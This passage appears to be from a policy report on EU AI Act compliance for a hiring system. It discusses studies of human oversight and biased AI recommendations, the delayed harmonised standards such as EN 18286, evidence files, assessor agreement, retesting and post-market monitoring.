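These experts had also graded every video themselves before they saw the AI's scores. A recruiter who opens a ready-made shortlist has formed no opinion to compare it with. An employer could copy the experts' procedure by hiding the score until the recruiter has made a provisional judgement, at least for a sample of applications.

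### Oversight of biased systems

Discrimination is harder to catch than a missed tumour, because each decision can look defensible. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who screened CVs online for 16 occupations. In each of 1,526 usable scenarios, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five people. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers controlled the AI's recommendations and made some racially biased.

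Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for well-paid jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When its bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. The advice also swayed participants who considered it poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to increase choices against the stereotype by 13%, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

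Most participants were not professional recruiters. Because the four candidates were equally good, following the AI was not a mistake in any single case. The bias appears only across many decisions, and each participant saw just four. A planted-error test of individual proposals would also miss it, because detecting it requires comparing the totals for each group.

Professionals behaved differently, but the result was not much better. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The experiment randomly varied whether participants had no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Each participant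 chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had done at adding up numbers or repaying a loan. Participants with the generic AI knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. Neither version removed the bias by nationality.

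Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this behavior as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. An auditor who saw only the logs would have judged the participants to be independent overseers because they often overrode the AI, but they did not do so in the cases where it discriminated. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

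### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and both together. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Two tasks from one of the experiments show this pattern.

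| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classify photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people were better than the AI, the two together scored 0.46 higher than the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which is a problem for providers who rely on such features to satisfy Article 14.

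The pattern is also a problem for the company's accuracy rule, which required the system to do at least as well as recruiters under normal conditions. Human review tended to make results worse when a system met that standard. The employer might do better to give recruiters the parts of the task that the system can't do, such as ringing an applicant about an unexplained gap. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

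The overall loss is less certain than it looks, because the individual results varied greatly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The experiments end in June 2023, and today's models are much stronger. Stronger models outperform their overseers more often, so the loss may well have become more relevant.

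A wider problem is that most empirical work, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. In an encouraging exception from 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied American child-welfare staff whose software had miscalculated some risk scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Unlike most laboratory participants, they had their own information about each case.

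### Green's case against relying on oversight

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of government algorithms, and found two flaws. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies call for, and because the policies are written as if people can, they legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer objections to a bad system by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

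Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

One response is to accept the diagnosis and make oversight testable. While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials of oversight as part of the conformity assessment. It argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if people could not prevent its biases. The adopted Act does not require such trials. Langer, Lazar and Baum see a choice between checklists, which are cheap but may certify oversight that doesn't work, and experiments, which are informative but expensive. They suggest using experiments where a checklist gives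 no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

Another reply is that Green's critics and supporters both focus too much on the person reviewing each output. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight: people who correct single outputs, people who watch aggregate results and can have the system retrained, and people who enforce rules and contracts. When they applied their template to a hiring case, they found that two formally appointed overseers might each leave the work to the other. Gaudeul and colleagues also want to replace reliance on individuals with an integrated system that includes a review of overrides.

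The institutional reply fits the evidence on bias, which is visible only in aggregate data. It doesn't fully answer Green, because a company can set up three useless layers of oversight as easily as one. The testable reply is stronger on that point, because a catch rate of 30% would make it hard to present the recruiter as a safeguard. Even a good result would not settle whether employers should rank people by software at all, a part of Green's argument that no experiment can answer. His democratic review was designed for public agencies and would be hard to apply to a private employer, but his demand for evidence before adoption applies equally to both.

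The software company can build that demand into its risk management. Unless a test shows that recruiters reduce errors, the company should assume they don't and ensure that the system meets its limits for accuracy and bias without their help.

### Can the provider answer for the employer's staff?

The provider can reasonably object to a pass mark that depends on the recruiters, because it doesn't hire them, train them or set their workload. The wording of Article 14 partly supports this objection, since it requires the provider to deliver a system that people "can" effectively oversee and to enable them to do so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) interprets the provider's duty this way, and treats the overseer's competence, training and authority as the employer's responsibility under Article 26.

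A provider can test whether people are able to oversee its system effectively. If 21 typical recruiters with the recommended training and three minutes per application catch only 30% of the errors, the design doesn't enable effective oversight, regardless of who employs them. The provider can therefore be held to a result under stated conditions, much as a carmaker is responsible for a car's braking distance on a dry road but not for a driver who is looking at a phone.

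The employer then has to maintain those conditions and check the result locally. It can't practically plant 168 errors, but ten are enough to reveal a serious problem. A team with a true catch rate of 80% would catch five or fewer out of ten only about 3% of the time. If that happens, the employer can repeat the test with the full three minutes per application. If the catch rate recovers, the workload was probably the cause. If it stays low at several employers that follow the instructions, the cause is more likely the product or a flaw in the provider's original test.

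The weakness of this division is that the provider chooses the test conditions. It could test recruiters who have ten minutes per application and a quiet room, publish a high catch rate, and blame any customer whose recruiters catch fewer errors. Timing data from pilot customers would show whether the stated conditions are realistic. If the median customer allows 45 seconds per application, the provider should also test at 45 seconds and publish that result.

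*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does, until the high-risk duties apply in December 2027. It also notes that in February 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adjusted the rules of evidence for AI cases. The paper therefore examines commitments whose cost depends on the outcome, as well as how large a penalty a court would enforce. For example, an employer could insist on a partial refund if the catch rate under the agreed conditions falls below 60% in two consecutive tests. This would give the provider a reason to care about recruiters it doesn't employ. But rejected applicants would get nothing from the refund because they are not parties to the contract.

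## Standards, evidence files and who judges compliance

The software company now has test results for its data, its system's robustness and its recruiters' reviews, but it chose every pass mark itself. Whether those results count as compliance depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If a provider follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, public authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. Without such a standard, the provider has to prove conformity itself.

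### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard goes through five stages:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. A technical committee writes a draft. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards body.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body.
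4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

Only the fifth stage creates the presumption of conformity, and it applies only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", in the words of the European Commission's 2025 request. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. A provider should read that annex first, because a standard can include a lot of material on a subject without covering the legal requirement.

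The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025. It asked for standards in ten areas, including data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For data, it asked for standards on governance procedures and the quality of data sets, including their "representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness". For robustness, it asked for specifications that take account of errors, faults and the system's interaction with its surroundings. For oversight, it asked for measures that let users understand, monitor and influence the system. The Commission left the choice of limits to the committee, which can pass that choice on to providers.

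In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it will review standards using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Applied strictly, these criteria would count against a robustness standard that told providers to pick a threshold and justify it. But the Commission could decide that a justified choice isn't arbitrary, and nobody will know which view it takes until it reviews such a standard.

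### Why the standards are late

The first deadline was April 2025. Two months earlier, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against the checklist and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and the new one of August 2025.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the plan. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the draft would skip the formal vote, and any comments would be dealt with in the next version of the standard.

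The last measure is the most open to objection. If a trade union points out during the enquiry that a draft sets no minimum time for human review, its comment can't change the edition that companies will first rely on. CEN and CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary, and stress that the enquiry stays open to everyone, but this doesn't address the complaint that comments would take effect too late.

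The standards were meant to be available by the last quarter of 2026. By then the EU had postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late.

### What exists in December 2026

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for AI providers, is finished. Sources give different dates for it because they refer to different events. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and it was out by 24 July, when BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced it. The European Parliament's research service gives October 2026, which matches the standard's citation in the Official Journal. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 made that citation on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

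CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called EN 18286 "harmonized" on 30 July, but a company that followed the standard in August had no legal presumption of conformity.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development |
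| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft dated November 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, Parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Accuracy, robustness | prEN 18229, Parts 4 and 5 | Projects began in August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Separate project | In development |

EN 18286 took about a year to get from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same speed, the cybersecurity standard would be cited in spring 2027 and the bias standard around November 2027, just before the duties for hiring systems start to apply. The standards on accuracy and robustness are at an earlier stage, so the software company should plan to launch without them.

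### What a quality-management standard can prove

EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires a provider to have written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management, record-keeping and incident reports. Most of its criteria therefore concern process. An auditor can check that the software company has a procedure for label audits, that someone is responsible for it, and that the last three releases followed it. These checks are useful, especially for a company that might otherwise skip its robustness test when busy.

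The auditor doesn't have to find out whether the labels are right. Suppose the company's procedure allows 15% of labels to be wrong, and an audit finds 14%. The company has followed its procedure, but its data are still poor. The same problem can arise with a layout test that has a generous limit, or a training course for recruiters that nobody has tested. CEN-CENELEC's announcement says the standard "addresses" human oversight and data quality, which a hurried buyer could mistake for a presumption of conformity with Articles 10 and 14.

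A release that the company stopped is the best evidence such an audit can offer about the system itself. If the records show that version 3.2 failed the layout test and stayed off the market until engineers fixed it, the limit had some effect on what the company released.

Many companies already follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, but certification to it is not a substitute for meeting Article 17. The European Commission judged the standard unsuitable for that article, citing basic differences in how the two texts define "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. Under the Act, risk means harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a procedure designed mainly to protect the company's own objectives can miss such harm.

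### Who carries out the assessment

The route depends on the type of system.

| System | Assessor before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including hiring | The provider, under internal control |
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies cited standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, in other cases | A notified body |
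| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, usually a notified body |

The market surveillance authority, instead of a private notified body, assesses some biometric systems for police, migration or asylum authorities. The choice in the second row is theoretical for now because it depends on fully applying standards that don't exist yet.

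Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical file to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the development process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the file. EN 18286 helps with only the first of these checks.

Where standards are missing, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write **common specifications** itself, and following them gives the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. First, the request for standards must have failed in some way, for instance because the standards organisations missed the deadline or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, there must be no cited standard for the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period. The first condition looks satisfied, but the second is debatable while drafts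 are still progressing.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Guidance is easier to produce but carries no presumption of conformity, so a provider that followed it would still have to prove that its system complies.

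### Arguing compliance without a standard

A provider without a standard has to supply the argument that a standard would have made for it. Take the limit of 2% on shortlisted applicants who lose their place because of a two-column layout. The number alone persuades no one. The company could support it like this:

- **Harm:** a person who loses their place this way may lose the chance of a job for a reason unrelated to the work.
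- **Comparison:** when recruiters unknowingly read the same applications twice, a month apart, they reversed their own decision in 6% of cases (an invented figure).
- **Feasibility:** two further rounds of repairs to the file converter lowered the share by less than 0.1 percentage points each.
- **Method:** the draft international standard on neural-network robustness also tells providers to justify each threshold and fix it before the test.

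International standards and European draft standards are good evidence for a company's choice of methods because they show what specialists consider sound practice. Drafts may change, so the company should record which version it used. It should also give the reasons against its own choice. If a competitor promises a different figure, such as 1%, an inspector will probably find out, so it is better to explain the difference in the file than to leave it out.

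### The evidence file

The technical file can run to hundreds of pages, so an assessor needs a summary that links each duty to a criterion, a result and the underlying records. The results in these three rows are invented.

| Duty | Criterion | Result | Records | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | At most 1% of labels in the testing data are wrong, with 95% confidence | No errors in a random sample of 299 | Sampling program, both checkers' answers, interview calendars | The label shows who was invited, which may reflect employers' prejudices |
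| Robustness (Article 15) | At most 2% of shortlisted applicants lose their place when the CV has two columns (upper 95% limit, exact method) | First run failed, with 30 of 2,000. After a repair, 26 of a fresh 2,000; upper limit 1.8% | Both sets of files, scores before and after, repair log | Covers one layout and only applicants already on the shortlist |
| Oversight (Article 14) | Recruiters' review at least halves the number of errors (upper 95% limit) | 168 planted errors before review, 46 errors after it; upper limit 66 | List of planted errors, screen recordings, time per proposal | Eight errors per recruiter; three minutes per application, which some customers won't allow |

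In the oversight row, the recruiters missed 34 of the planted errors and introduced 12 new ones. The upper limit of 66 allows for differences between the 21 recruiters and is below the 84 that the criterion permits.

An assessor with only a day could first check that each criterion was written before its test was run. A version-control system can show this more reliably than a date typed into a document. Next, the assessor could pick one result and have someone recalculate it from the stored records. The version number in the test log should also match the version on sale, because a company that tested version 4.0 and sold 4.1 has no direct evidence for the product its customers use.

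The evidence file should include failed robustness runs. A file that shows only passes may mean that the system is excellent, that someone deleted the failures, or that the limits were too easy to meet.

### Whether assessors agree

Even with a good file, two assessors may disagree. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), by Bill Marino, Rosco Hunter and colleagues, gives some idea of how often. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, some with violations built in. Each excerpt related to Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15. Three people with legal training then rated how likely the system was to comply, on a scale from 1 to 5.

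The raters' agreement was about 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. That is just below the 0.67 that researchers, by a common rule of thumb, want for tentative conclusions, and they want at least 0.80 for firm ones. The raters agreed more than chance would predict, but a provider could reasonably fear that its result would depend on who read the file.

Marino and colleagues also had language models rate the same excerpts. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 0.86 for agreement with the median of the human ratings. This doesn't show that the model judged better than the people, because the human figure uses a different coefficient and compares individuals with each other, whereas a median smooths out individual quirks. A language model had also written the excerpts, and their violations may be easier for another model to spot than those in a real company's file.

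Models have improved a great deal since then, so a provider can sensibly use one to look for gaps before an inspector does. But the people and the models judged only descriptions, so they could not rerun a test or discover that a description was false. A well-written file for a bad system might have misled all of them.

The study doesn't show how much numerical criteria would help. Such criteria should remove one kind of disagreement, since two assessors who accept a 2% threshold will both fail a system with an upper limit of 2.2%. They can still disagree about whether 2% was the right threshold. The software company could cheaply check for disagreement by giving its file to three outsiders who don't confer. Where their verdicts differ, the criterion or its justification probably needs rewriting.

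### Retesting after a change

A **substantial modification** requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines it as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes don't count if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical file. If the company retrains its model every quarter, it should describe in the first file which data it will add, which tests it will repeat and which results will stop a release. The exemption may not cover every planned retraining, because the wording refers to systems that continue to learn, so the company should get advice on that point.

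Smaller changes need tests too, though not all of them.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| An employer's software exports dates in a new format | Import and fault tests |
| Quarterly retraining | Data checks on the new records, then accuracy, bias and robustness tests |
| A redesigned review screen | User tests and the planted-error test |
| Sales to hospitals in a new country | Everything, with a new conformity assessment if this changes the intended purpose |

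Repeated testing creates a statistical trap. Under a rule with 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. If the engineers produce ten such versions and test each on an independent sample, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The company can avoid this by choosing the best candidate on its validation data and running the release test only on that one. Reusing one test set for years doesn't solve the problem, because engineers gradually learn which changes improve the score on it.

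### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to a plan in the technical file. This is difficult for the shortlisting system because its worst errors are rare and hidden. The employer with 30 vacancies a month has 200 applicants for each, or 6,000 in total, of whom about 300 are qualified. The system leaves 4,800 applicants off its lists, and a recruiter re-reads a random 5% of their applications.

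| | Recall of 93% | Recall of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people left off per month | 21 | 45 |
| Expected number in the 5% sample, one employer | About 1 | About 2 |
| Expected number in the 5% sample, 50 such employers | About 53 | About 113 |

Fifty employers pooling their figures would notice within a month if a system missed twice as many qualified people as a sound one, but a single employer couldn't tell. Only the provider can combine the figures, so its contracts should require each customer to re-read a sample and report the totals. The plan also needs a trigger, say 70 missed qualified people in a month, and a description of what happens then, because a promise to "review performance regularly" doesn't commit the company to any specific action.

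Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident to the authorities immediately after establishing a link between the incident and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Serious incidents include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the system could qualify.

### When sector rules take over

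Other laws can replace parts of this procedure. A medical device with AI goes through the assessment that medical device law already prescribes, and the same notified body also considers the AI Act's requirements. The manufacturer can combine the two sets of tests and keep the documents in one file.

If a bank provides a high-risk system, its compliance with financial rules on internal governance counts as compliance with most of Article 17. It doesn't count for risk management, monitoring after sale or incident reports, and it doesn't affect the requirements for data, robustness or oversight.

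A maker of cars, aircraft or machinery should look for criteria in its sector's own law before adapting any from the AI Act. Sector regulators may well produce usable limits first, because they deal with fewer uses and have long records of accidents. No equivalent regulator approves recruitment software, so its makers can't expect many limits from a sector regulator.

### Private committees and public rights

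Corporate Europe Observatory, an organisation that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission whether it was risky to rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act. It argued that such standards had dealt mainly with product safety and now had to address fundamental rights explicitly for the first time. The European Commission (2025) replied only that putting fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" that the development of standards has to address properly. Galvagna (2023) had already argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

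Corporate Europe Observatory found that 54 of the JTC 21 committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Euronews, 2025). Civil society accounted for 9%. In reply, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and academia or were independent.

The two counts are closer than they seem. If 78 of the 143 came from companies and consultancies, the other 65, or 45%, did not. Reclassifying seven consultants as independents would make that group a majority. Outsiders can't check which count is right, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts revealing who said what. The headcount may matter less than the time each side can give to the work. The EU gives the trade union confederation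 an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work across all industries. A large technology company can easily spend more than that on AI standards alone.

The Commission's defence of industry's role is partly persuasive. Drafting a robustness test requires people who have built the kind of system being tested, and companies are the main users of the result. The Commission argues that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude every expert who works for an AI provider. But Corporate Europe Observatory also asked for less drastic measures, such as publishing experts' affiliations and having consultants disclose their clients, neither of which would exclude anyone.

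The courts have settled part of the dispute about access. In the *James Elliott* case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four of them, most of which concerned toy safety. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law. By that reasoning, it has had to disclose EN 18286 since the standard was cited in October. DIN (2026) sells the German edition from €149.80. At that price, a full set of ten standards would cost about €1,500, which is little for the software company but a lot for a rejected applicant who wants to know what the system had to comply with.

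The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't apply to drafts because they have no legal effect, and that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, points out that the court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. The public therefore has the finished text but no record of why the committee rejected an alternative.

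The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory and closed it without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review before approval was meaningful, but urged more transparency. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole standards system that would make it faster and give smaller companies a larger role, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

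The critics are right that decisions about rights need more openness than the committee offers. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and a member state or the European Parliament can object formally after citation, but these checks apply only to what the standard contains. If the committee leaves the limits open to avoid deciding questions of rights, each provider decides those questions alone, without a public enquiry or a vote, and records its answer in a technical file that applicants have no general right to see. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant may be able to get the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, but the article doesn't entitle the applicant to know the error rate that the software company considered acceptable.
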